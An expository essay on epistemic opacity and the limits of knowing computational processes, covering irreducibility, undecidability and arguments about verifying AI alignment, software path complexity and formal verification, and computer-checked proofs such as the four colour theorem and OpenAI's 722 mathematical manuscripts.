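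In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the related idea of weak emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. Humphreys applies the term to patterns that appear in simulations of many interacting agents and that traditional modelling cannot generate. A common example comes from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, where one pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down.

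Bedau's definition depends on whether another derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. The triangles of Rule 90 were therefore never weakly emergent, even before anyone noticed their connection with Pascal's triangle. A claim that a pattern is weakly emergent is about as uncertain as a claim of irreducibility, because people usually know only that nobody has found a shortcut.

### Predicting a process and knowing its steps

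An irreducible process is unpredictable in the sense that nobody can get its result much sooner than by running it, but it need not be opaque. Running Rule 30 for 50 steps takes 2,600 cell updates, which a patient person could do on squared paper in an afternoon. That person would then know every step, whether or not a shortcut exists.

A predictable process can also be opaque. Running Rule 90 for 8,388,608 steps from a single live cell takes about 7 × 10^13 updates, and a person who checked one per second would need more than two million years. But because 8,388,608 is a power of 2, anyone who knows the formula can predict that exactly two cells will be live at the end.

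Irreducibility still matters for opacity because it would rule out one remedy. In the pendulum case, a physicist could replace a long computation with a formula that gives nearly the same result and that a student can check. If a process is irreducible, no equally exact formula can replace the computation, so people who cannot follow all its steps have no shorter method to follow instead. They may still be able to predict a few features. For instance, anyone can see from the rule that the leftmost cell of the Rule 30 pattern is live at every step.

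### Rule 110 and universal computation

More is known about Rule 110, which is as short as Rule 90 and Rule 30 but has a different set of eight assignments. Cook (2004), in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, proved Wolfram's conjecture that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Small patterns called gliders move across the row, and their collisions process symbols. Cook used these gliders to imitate a very simple computer that deletes the first symbol of a string at each step and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next word from a repeating list to the end.

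According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, a page on a wiki about unusual programming languages, the construction needs infinite repeating patterns on both sides of the row, and nobody knows whether finitely many live cells would be enough. Wolfram notes more generally that universality requires only that suitable starting rows exist, so it implies nothing about a particular row. For example, a row of dead cells stays dead under Rule 110, so its future is entirely predictable.

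Universality does limit what a general method can do. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no program can produce a universal Turing machine's results much faster than the machine itself on every input. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 very quickly from every starting row, they could also very quickly solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

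The halting theorem implies that no general method can answer certain questions about Rule 110, such as whether a given glider will ever appear.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Turing's theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop has a short proof:

1. Suppose someone has written such an algorithm, H. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
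2. Anyone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

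The proof puts no limit on the time or memory that H may use, so a better computer would not help. The difficulty lies in programs that never stop, because no method recognises all of them. If a program does stop, one can find that out by running it and waiting.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose that a program that never gives any output lacks the property (if it has the property, consider the opposite property instead), and let G be a program that has it. For any program M and input x, we can build a new program that first runs M on x and then, if M stops, behaves like G. The new program has the property if and only if M stops on x, so an algorithm for the property would also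 solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

Both theorems are about methods that work for all programs. For a single program and a single input, either an algorithm that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs forever" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Whether Rule 30's centre column ever repeats is also a single question, so the halting theorem doesn't make it unanswerable. A proof might be impossible from the axioms mathematicians now accept, since for any sound formal system, some program runs forever but the system can't prove it. Nobody has shown that this is the case for Rule 30.

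The theorems limit every computing agent, but not every possible knower. A hypothetical agent might perform the first step of a program in half a minute, the second in a quarter of a minute, and so on. After one minute it would have had time for infinitely many steps and would know whether the program stopped. Such an agent probably cannot exist, but the obstacle would be physical. In 1939 Turing described machines that consult an "oracle", an unexplained source of correct answers to questions such as whether a program halts. No algorithm with the same oracle can answer every halting question about these machines, but a stronger oracle could. Whether humans are computing agents is disputed. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that they are not, but have not persuaded most logicians.

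### Are AI systems undecidable?

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume a judge function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI program, whether all its outputs will pass. This correctly proves that no general checker exists.

Unlike an arbitrary program, a neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops. If inputs are at most L bits long, a checker can try all of them, and Melo and colleagues accept that the question is then decidable. But in practice there are too many inputs to try. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tested 10^18 prompts per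 second would need about 230 trillion times the present age of the universe to test them all. There are about as many prompts of sixteen tokens as atoms in the observable universe, and people routinely give language models prompts of many thousands of tokens.

This limits only those finite agents that try every input, and ordinary software raises the same problem. A proof can cover all inputs at once. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network whose last step squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so we know without testing that its outputs lie in that range. It is much harder to prove that its answers are honest or harmless, partly because nobody knows how to write the judge function.

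Undecidability can arise when a program runs the network in a loop. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, and reads the text again. Most systems stop after a maximum number of tokens. But without that limit, a system that can read and write to a memory that grows as needed may be able to carry out any computation. If it can, no algorithm can answer every question about what such systems will eventually do.

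Undecidability requires unbounded memory. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Rule 30 on a closed ring of n cells always ends up repeating, with a period of roughly 2^(0.63n) in Wolfram's measurements. If that trend continued, the period for a ring of 100 cells would be about 9 × 10^18 steps, so again, a question being decidable doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the answer. On an unlimited row, nobody knows whether even the centre column ever starts repeating.

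Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, which would in turn need a still bigger one to check it. But this regress doesn't prevent the first check. In their proof, an AI runs the checker inside itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such an AI needs at least as much computing power as the checker, so a smaller AI can't defeat a large checker this way. They propose building systems that always stop and replacing any output the judge function rejects with a harmless one, which would work if we had the judge function.

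A preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly capable general AI if it must never be wrong, cover every case and run in a reasonable time. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search would settle the question for any one fixed, finite system. But he thinks a guarantee has to hold for all possible finite hardware, and he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This again rules out a method for all statements, but it leaves open whether a proof exists for the one specification and few machines a developer usually has.

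Gumbau Mezquita also argues that if an AI can rewrite its own program, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after the next change. This does not follow from his theorem, and one of his examples contradicts it. There, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change turns any program into one that gives an output for no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. He proves only that no algorithm can tell, for every program, safe or unsafe, whether the change preserves its status.

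*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) is more careful. It applies Rice's theorem to traits such as being an "intelligent moral machine", but notes that particular cases can still be decidable. For an actual language model with a limited prompt length, the known obstacle to checking its behaviour completely is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability.

### Candidates for a limit on any knower

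Fitch's theorem, in the form Medeiros uses, shows that for every agent who is not omniscient, there is a truth that agent cannot know but another can. The same argument works for all agents at once. Suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it. Then "p is true, and nobody ever knows p" is also true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who did would know p, which would make the second half false. So if some truth is never known, there is a truth that nobody can know.

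This limit applies to any knower, provided that no agent is omniscient, but it has little to do with how hard p is to find out. Suppose that the centre cell of Rule 30 at step 10^30 is live and that nobody ever computes it. Then "The cell is live, and nobody ever knows that it is live" is an unknowable truth. A sufficiently powerful computer could still have computed the cell, and everything else in the run is knowable too. Only the combination of the cell's state with our ignorance of it is unknowable.

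The physicist David Wolpert proposed a different limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), which applies to any device that is part of the universe it makes predictions about. Such a device could be a box with a lamp that lights up green for yes and red for no. Suppose the box is asked, "Will your lamp be red?" A red light would mean no when the correct answer is yes, and a green light would mean yes when the correct answer is no. The box is wrong either way, however fast it is and whatever method it uses.

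A second box could answer that question correctly, but two boxes cannot both predict each other in every case. Suppose someone asks box A whether B's lamp will be green, and asks box B whether A's lamp will be red. A is right only if the lamps have the same colour, and B is right only if they have different colours, so at least one box is wrong. This argument assumes that people can choose the two questions independently.

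Wolpert's argument, unlike Turing's, does not assume that the devices follow algorithms, so it also covers a box with an oracle. Wolpert applies it to measurement and memory as well as to prediction. The argument assumes that an answer is a physical state of the device, so it limits every knower in the physical world but not one outside it. An outside observer could know in advance what colour each lamp will be.

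The limit does not make the boxes opaque, even to physical knowers. Anybody can read the lamps once they are lit, and an engineer who opened the boxes could perhaps follow every step that led to the wrong answer.

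## A thousand-line program that cannot be tested on every path

The halting theorem is about programs that may run forever. The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner argue that even if a program is certain to stop, nobody can find out everything about its errors unless it is very short. *Software Intensive Science* (Symons and Horner 2014) based this claim mainly on how slow humans are. Symons and Horner later extended it to every finite agent.

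A thousand-line program without loops takes at most a thousand steps in one run, and a patient person can follow them all, so a single run is not opaque. But people who rely on the program also need to know how it would behave in other runs, including how often and under what conditions it would go wrong, which Symons and Horner call its error distribution.

### Counting the paths

A path is one complete route through a program. In Symons and Horner's example, line 5 sends the computer to line 100 if a mass is less than 10 units and to line 6 otherwise. This branch creates two paths. A second branch makes four, a third makes eight, and so on. Symons and Horner call the total the program's path complexity. They estimate that real software has about one branch per ten lines, so a program of M lines has about 2^(M/10) paths.

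| Lines | Branches | Paths | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | about 10^9 | about 1 second |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 10^30,103 | about 3 × 10^30,086 years |

Symons and Horner put the limit of practical testing at about 300 lines, or 2^30 paths. They give 2^30 as roughly 10^8, but it is about 10^9, so testing every path at one test a second would take 34 years rather than the five to ten they allow. The error hardly matters, because a fast machine could finish almost at once and 40 more lines would multiply the number of paths by sixteen.

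The formula is only a rule of thumb. Two branches that check the same condition give two possible paths, not four, so the formula can overestimate the number of paths. It can also underestimate it, because each extra pass through a loop is a new path.

### The post-human agent

In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner replace the human tester with what they call a post-human agent, which has no specifically human weaknesses. Only mathematics, conventional statistics, the speed of light and the finite time available in the universe constrain it.

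They argue that such an agent cannot assume that statistics applies to a program's errors. Without statistics, testing every path is the only known method that always works, and there are too many paths to test. They add that proofs of correctness based on models of the software do not avoid the problem. If they are right, the limit holds for all finite agents, even for programs to which the halting theorem is no obstacle.

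They estimate that testing every path of the thousand-line program, at one path a second, would take 10^13 lifetimes of the universe. By "lifetime" they seem to mean the universe's age so far, which they round to 10^17 seconds. The current figure of 13.8 billion years gives about 3 × 10^12 lifetimes, so their estimate is roughly right.

They then suppose that a machine does all the testing and that each result has to travel one metre to a collection point. Light takes about 3.3 billionths of a second to cover that distance. If the machine completed one test in that time, the whole job would take about 9,700 times the present age of the universe, which is close to their figure of 10^4.

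However, this assumes that the agent runs its tests one after another. If one test takes a thousand operations, a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second could test every path of the thousand-line program in about 40 million years, and a million of these machines could do it in 40 years. Nobody will build that many for this purpose, but the definition of the post-human agent does not rule them out.

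Symons and Horner reply that some testing cannot run in parallel. A large climate simulation, for instance, cannot be split into anything smaller than a whole run. That is true of a single run, but different paths belong to different runs, which different machines can carry out at the same time.

They also argue that collecting reports from M machines at an average distance d takes a time of about Md/c, where c is the speed of light. That would be true if each report had to wait for the one before, but reports can travel together, and machines along the way can add them up. The delay then depends mainly on the distance to the farthest machine. More machines take up more space, so there is still a limit, but it is much weaker than Md/c.

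For longer programs, no arrangement of machines could test every path. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. Even if each operation had tested one path, they would not have covered a program with 400 branches, or about 4,000 lines. The flight software of the Boeing 777, which Symons and Horner mention, has about a million lines. No finite agent could therefore test all its paths, whereas testing every path of the thousand-line program is beyond people with present machines.

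### What tests and samples can show

Even testing every path would not reveal every error. A program that only calculates 1/x has a single path, and it passes a test with x = 5 but fails when x = 0. But a program whose only input is one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible runs, however many branches it contains, and a computer running a million tests a second could try them all in 72 minutes. Symons and Horner answer that they are considering all possible software, and that some programs need as many test inputs as they have paths. They are right about the worst case, but the length of a program does not determine how hard it is to test.

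Their claim about statistics is the weakest part of the argument. They point out that statistical inference requires errors to behave like a random variable, a quantity with well-defined probabilities. Programmers can always write code whose errors don't, and a finite sample of tests might miss it. They conclude that the agent cannot know that statistics applies.

But testers can supply the randomness themselves. They can choose inputs at random by a fixed rule and record whether each output is right. If 3,000 such tests produce no failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand inputs chosen by that rule would cause a failure. This calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the program, so a program of 300 lines needs as many tests as one of a million lines.

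In the 2014 article, Symons and Horner arrive at a very different figure. They calculate that the necessary sample grows exponentially with the number of paths, and that even for a program with 10^8 paths, checking that the sample was random would take about 100^100,000,000 seconds. They treat every path as a separate dimension, but estimating the overall failure rate does not require this. They also say that a sample that missed a peculiar part of the program would not be random. But random samples often miss small groups, and the 5 per cent of doubt allows for this.

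Random testing has serious limits. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion tests, and the result may not hold if people later use the program on a different kind of input. Most importantly for science, a tester has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one, and scientists often run a simulation because they don't know the answer.

The dispute also matters for computational reliabilism, the view that a scientist may believe the result of an opaque process if the process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) objects that if Symons and Horner are right about statistics, it is unclear how anyone could establish a program's success rate. Random testing can establish that rate wherever the right answers are known, so the objection has force mainly for simulations with no known answers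 to check against.

Symons and Horner have good reason to worry about scientific software. They cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to at most one significant digit. If a program with that accuracy controlled a nuclear reactor whose coolant had to stay between 500 and 525 degrees Fahrenheit, the error of about 100 degrees would be disastrous. But Hatton's study is also evidence that people can learn a good deal about a program's errors without testing all its paths, since nobody could have tested every path in programs of this size.

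### A proof that covers every path

Imagine a program that reads 100 answers, each yes or no, and adds one to a counter whenever the answer is yes. It has 100 branches and therefore 2^100 paths. We can still prove that the counter never goes above 100:

1. Before the first answer, the counter is 0.
2. Each answer either raises the counter by one or leaves it alone. So if the counter is at most k after k answers, it is at most k + 1 after the next one.
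3. After 100 answers, the counter is therefore at most 100.

The argument covers both sides of each branch without listing the combinations across branches. When programmers carry out this kind of reasoning in exact logic, usually with a computer checking each step, they call it formal verification.

The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, always behaves as its specification requires. Code of that length has about 10^262 paths by Symons and Horner's rule, too many to test even with the whole universe as a computer.

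The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on proving the kernel and the rest on tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

Symons and Horner discuss proofs based on models, though not seL4. Their main target is model checking, in which a program automatically searches a diagram of a system's possible states for violations of a rule. They confuse states with the paths between them when they say that a complete diagram must be at least as complex as the program's set of paths. The counting program has 2^100 paths but only 5,151 states, each a combination of position and counter value, and a model checker can visit each state once. The number of states does explode in many real programs, as it would in the counting program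 if it had to remember all 100 answers, so the difficulty is common but not inevitable.

Symons and Horner also say that proofs work only for programs in a restricted language, which reduces what people can compute. The seL4 team excluded some features of C, such as the "goto" command, but a language without "goto" can still express every computation. They also object that nobody has an error-free compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The 2009 proof assumed a correct compiler, but in 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed that assumption by extending the proof to the machine code.

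Symons and Horner's remaining objection is that the tool that checks the proof is also software, so another tool has to check it, and so on, until somebody tests a tool on every path. They think every tool will be too complex for that, since even a part that only recognises the keywords of C++ has at least 10^45 paths. But this regress can also end with a tool small enough for people to read and reason about. Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, passes every inference through a small core for this reason, and machine-checked mathematics depends on the same idea. Symons and Horner accept in a footnote that people could prove some simple device drivers correct by hand, which would mean that testing every path is not the only alternative to statistics.

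None of this refutes their conclusion as worded. They say that a post-human agent cannot "in general" determine a program's errors, and they define "in general" as "for all cases of interest". One verified kernel doesn't show that a proof is available for every interesting program. But if some programs with 10^262 paths can be verified by proof and others cannot, the number of paths does not set the limit.

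Proof is also harder to apply to scientific software than to a kernel. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and scientists seldom have a complete one. In one exception, Sylvie Boldo and colleagues proved a bound on the total error, including rounding error, of a short C program that solves the equation for waves on a string.

### Angius and Primiero

The journal that published the 2014 article also carried comments by two philosophers of computing, Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts the main argument but denies that it sets software apart from the rest of science. A physicist cannot check a law in every case either, and Angius compares the untested paths of a program with the old problem of induction, the step from observed cases to a general law.

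Symons and Horner do see a difference, because Newton's laws contain no "if" and so have only one path. A further reason to see one is that many physical quantities change smoothly, so measurements at 10 and 20 units are some evidence about 15, whereas a program may branch to entirely different instructions at 15. But this is a difference of degree, since nature also changes suddenly, as when water boils.

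Angius also pointed to methods that find errors systematically, such as model checking and static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agree that scientists use these methods too little. But they object that static analysis cannot take into account values that appear only when the program runs, and that model checking establishes facts about a model of the software rather than the software itself.

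Some static analysers handle the missing values by reasoning about all possible values at once, usually as ranges. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée took under two hours to prove that the Airbus A340's flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, was free of division by zero and certain other basic errors. It did not prove that the software flies the aircraft correctly. Such a proof is about a model, and Horner and Symons are right that it cannot rule out a broken chip. But path complexity is also a property of a model, because they calculate it from a diagram of the program's possible paths.

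Primiero was more sympathetic. He took path complexity to measure an uncertainty in the computing process itself, and he suggested that code, unlike a law of nature, depends on its user. Horner and Symons instead say that the number of paths in a program is often definite, and that the uncertainty comes partly from the lack of a general method for finding out how the errors are distributed. They agree with the spirit of his suggestion about the user but are more cautious, because they regard path complexity as an objective constraint that does not depend on the user.

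### Is the opacity just bad engineering?

Newman argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* that a person's inability to follow every path is irrelevant. Engineers have always managed complexity by dividing a system into parts that people can survey. Suppose a thousand-line program consists of ten modules with ten branches each. Each module has 1,024 paths, so testing the modules separately takes 10,240 tests instead of about 10^30. This works only if each module affects the others through a few well-defined channels.

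According to Newman, developers of simulations often neglect this. They take shortcuts to get a program running, and the shortcuts later cause errors and extra maintenance, a burden that software engineers call technical debt. He applies the diagnosis to climate models, which scientists often assemble from older programs that nobody designed to work together. In some, the ocean and atmosphere parts used different grids and coastlines, which may be why those models failed to conserve energy.

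His evidence comes from studies of real software projects. In one, Li and colleagues examined 17 years of defect records from a large commercial system. Defects that involved several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as those in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to remain in the next release. About 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were in 20 per cent of the components, so better design could prevent many of them. But they are also the defects that separate tests of the modules are most likely to miss, so good engineering reduces the problem of combinations but does not eliminate it.

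Some opacity is probably not caused by carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nicole Saam's remark that processes can be opaque simply "because they are complex". Newman himself mentions a study in which three climate models had relatively few recorded defects compared with three open-source projects. He notes that the comparison may be unfair because climate modellers may record defects differently or have come to accept some of them.

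Newman also denies that opacity justifies a post-anthropocentric epistemology, a theory of knowledge in which humans are neither the only knowers nor the standard for knowing. He thinks Humphreys in effect asks people to give up their critical judgment and accept the machine as a superior authority. Scientists do trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, but they question those colleagues, discuss the work with them, and notice how well they explain it. Newman holds that people cannot manage their trust in an instrument this way.

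Newman is right that opacity gives a program no authority and that a badly designed program deserves less trust. But Humphreys asked how people should evaluate methods that exceed their abilities, and one can ask that without deferring to any machine. Newman presented the paper in 2015, and his point about conversation is now dated. Today's language models can answer questions about their own work, although their answers may not describe what they actually did.

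### Opacity without an agent

Newman attributes opacity to the developers, and Humphreys attributes it to the nature of the knower. Alvarado groups these explanations with those that cite a lack of technical skill, because they all trace opacity to some shortcoming of the people involved. In his view, they fail to explain some opacity, which he calls agent-neutral if it does not arise from an agent's limitations, and agent-independent if an agent with fewer limitations would be no better off.

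The opacity that comes from path complexity depends on the agent, even though the number of paths does not. The thousand-line program has 2^100 paths whoever is looking at it, but they are an obstacle only for someone who wants to know about all of them, is too slow to test them, and cannot find a proof. The obstacle also shrinks as the agent gets faster. One person making a test a second can cover about 300 lines in a working life, a million supercomputers can cover 1,000 lines in 40 years, and an agent with unlimited speed could cover a program of any finite length.

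A better example is a large parallel computer in which thousands of processors add numbers in whatever order they finish. Because the computer rounds at each addition, the order can change the last digits of the sum. If nothing records the order, a later investigator may be unable to work it out from the result, however fast or intelligent they are. Someone who had recorded the order would know it, so the opacity depends on what information the investigator has.

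Beisbart treats opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, which lets us talk about it as a feature of the process. A program could be opaque even if nobody ever studied it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But we still have to say whose knowledge the program would resist, and Beisbart means human knowledge.

Alvarado's point about explanation is more convincing. A person may be able to test one program completely but not another because the second has too many paths. An account that mentions only the agent can't explain this, since the person is the same in both cases. If a machine can test the second program, that is because it is faster than the person. An account that mentions only the program can't explain this difference, since the program hasn't changed.

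Humphreys' definition allows for opacity that is common to all finite agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an obstacle in an agent's nature affects every agent with the same nature, and being finite can be the relevant part of that nature. At the end of their paper, Symons and Horner imagine an agent without this restriction. An agent that could take in a program of any finite size within the life of its universe would, they write, be a variant of Spinoza's God, and it could find any error however many paths the program had.

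## Mathematical proofs too long for any person to read

A proof can cover every path of a program at once, but some proofs are too long for anyone to read. The first famous example is the proof of the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976 and published in 1977. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

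### How a computer helped prove the four colour theorem

There are infinitely many maps, so Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions, and every smaller map would need at most four. This smallest map could not contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that region to a point, colour the rest with four colours and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the region itself.

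Mathematicians call a part of a map reducible if they can show by an argument like this that the smallest map cannot contain it. To finish the proof, Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible parts, called configurations, such that the smallest map would have to contain at least one. Since it cannot contain any of them, the smallest map cannot exist.

Their list had 1,834 configurations. They showed largely by hand that no candidate for the smallest map could avoid all of them, and a computer took over a month to show that each was reducible. Each configuration sits inside a ring of other regions. Roughly speaking, the program had to show that every colouring of the ring extends to the regions inside, if necessary after swapping some colours outside. A ring of 14 regions, the largest size, has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

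Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, mistakenly write that the computer checked whether four colours were enough for each of the 1,834 graphs. That check would have been far easier, but it would not have proved the four-colour theorem, because colourings of separate parts may not fit together. The mistake does not affect their philosophical argument, which requires only that the program followed a method its programmers understood.

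The first serious error in Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem was in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt found it in 1981, after checking about 40 per cent of that part, and Appel and Haken corrected it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 configurations, but it also needs a computer.

### Tymoczko and Burge

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly empirical. Nobody can survey the whole proof, so in his view people who believe the theorem also rely on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That premise is about equipment and only experience can support it, so knowledge of the theorem would not be a priori, meaning justified by reason alone. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied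 that mathematics had always been empirical in this sense and that the computer had changed nothing.

Tyler Burge disagreed with all of them in 1998, comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician midway through a proof may remember proving a lemma that morning and carry on from there without first testing her memory. Her published paper will contain no premise about her memory. The reasoning she remembers supports her conclusion, and she may rely on it unless she has grounds to think her memory is faulty. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning for them. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

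One difficulty is that people can and should test a computer before they trust it, but nobody can test their memory without using it. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, answer that the tests only establish that the machine can do our reasoning, and that the ground for the theorem is the reasoning itself. This distinction may still hold even though failed tests would have removed the right to believe the result. A child learning arithmetic also needs years of correction before anyone should trust her sums, yet few people conclude that her sums are empirical.

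Both sides accept that a malfunction could have made the result wrong, so they mostly disagree about how to classify the knowledge. Even if Tymoczko is right, his conclusion applies only to people. A mind that could follow a month of computation would not have to assume that the computer worked correctly, so it could know the theorem a priori.

### A short program that checks a long proof

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working at Microsoft Research with help from Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The user writes a proof in formal logic, and a small core program called the kernel checks every inference. The proof assistant used to verify seL4 works the same way.

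Gonthier started from the proof with 633 configurations and formalised both halves in about 60,000 lines of Coq. For the half done by computer, he wrote a program inside Coq, proved that any configuration it reports as reducible really is reducible, and ran it there. A sceptic therefore no longer has to trust the older programs or the people who checked the rest by hand.

The sceptic still has to trust the kernel and the machine it runs on. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. An ordinary proof would seldom trigger such a bug by accident, and other programmers can write an independent checker to compare results. The sceptic also has to read the statement that Gonthier proved and its definitions, because a checker cannot verify that the formal definition of a map matches what mathematicians mean by one. A person can read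 both in an afternoon.

This method works for much longer proofs. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

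A single example proves the first half. Proving the second half requires ruling out all 2^7,825 ways of splitting the numbers, or about 10^2,355. Heule and his colleagues used symmetry and logic to reduce these to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. At one letter per byte, reading it at 25 letters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq.

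### Can a neural network give mathematical knowledge?

Duede and Davey argue that a person can gain a priori knowledge just from a computer's output, on the condition that the program is "mathematically transparent". They explain this term with two ideas from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People must know the procedure the program follows and be able to see how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken's program met the condition even though nobody could read the whole run. At any moment, its authors could have said which configuration the computer was working on and what it was doing with it.

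Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to tell whether four colours are enough for a graph, and that has never been wrong. If it classified all 1,834 graphs in the proof of the four-colour theorem in a minute, we might be able to say which graph it was processing at a given moment, but not how it was classifying that graph. They think the network's record would give us strong inductive support for its answers, but not mathematical knowledge. Burge had earlier said much the same about a genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

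Research on knots shows how inductive support can mislead. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) describes how a team of mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and three geometric quantities accounted for most of its success. The team used these quantities to formulate a conjecture that agreed with several large sets of data. They then constructed knots for which it was false, and proved a corrected version. Duede argues that the network's opacity did no harm, because the team used the network only as a guide to where to look and not in the proof.

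People can also check some outputs directly. In another project, a language model wrote and improved short programs that search for cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line, in a space where each coordinate has only three possible values. One program found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. Mathematicians could check the 512 points without knowing how the model produced the program.

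If a network produces a proof too long to check by hand, Duede and Davey recommend checking it with a transparent proof checker. A person who knows how the checker works can then learn that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even if nobody understands the network or could read the proof.

It is less clear who "we" are in this argument. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant have never read its kernel, so it is transparent only to its developers and perhaps a few hundred other people. The rest trust these people, as mathematicians do when they cite a published theorem without working through its proof. If that practice yields mathematical knowledge, a checked proof from a network probably does too.

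### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The argument became more pressing on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service.

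Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports such proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports them for about a third of the results, perhaps because it counts them differently. By contrast, when OpenAI published ten results earlier in the year, its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

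OpenAI says that some of the October results without Lean proofs could contain problems. It has promised to correct them quickly and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, will keep the earlier versions public. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

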